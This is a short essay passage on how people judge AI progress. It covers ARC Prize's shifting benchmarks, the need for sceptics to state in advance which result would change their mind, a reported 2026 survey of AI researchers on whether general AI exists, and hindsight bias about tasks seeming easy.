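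However, ARC Prize plans to keep replacing its tests as AI systems master them. This is a sensible way to find out what AI still can't do, but a sceptic who always points to the newest test will never have to concede. To avoid this, the sceptic needs to say, before anyone runs the test, which result would change their mind.

Without an agreed standard, people can look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. The survey defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said general AI already exists, while 52% said it still needs a fundamental breakthrough.

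Once people decide that a task was always easy for a machine, the machine's success may also seem inevitable to them. But if they realised the task was easy only after watching a machine do it, they had not worked that out from the explanation.
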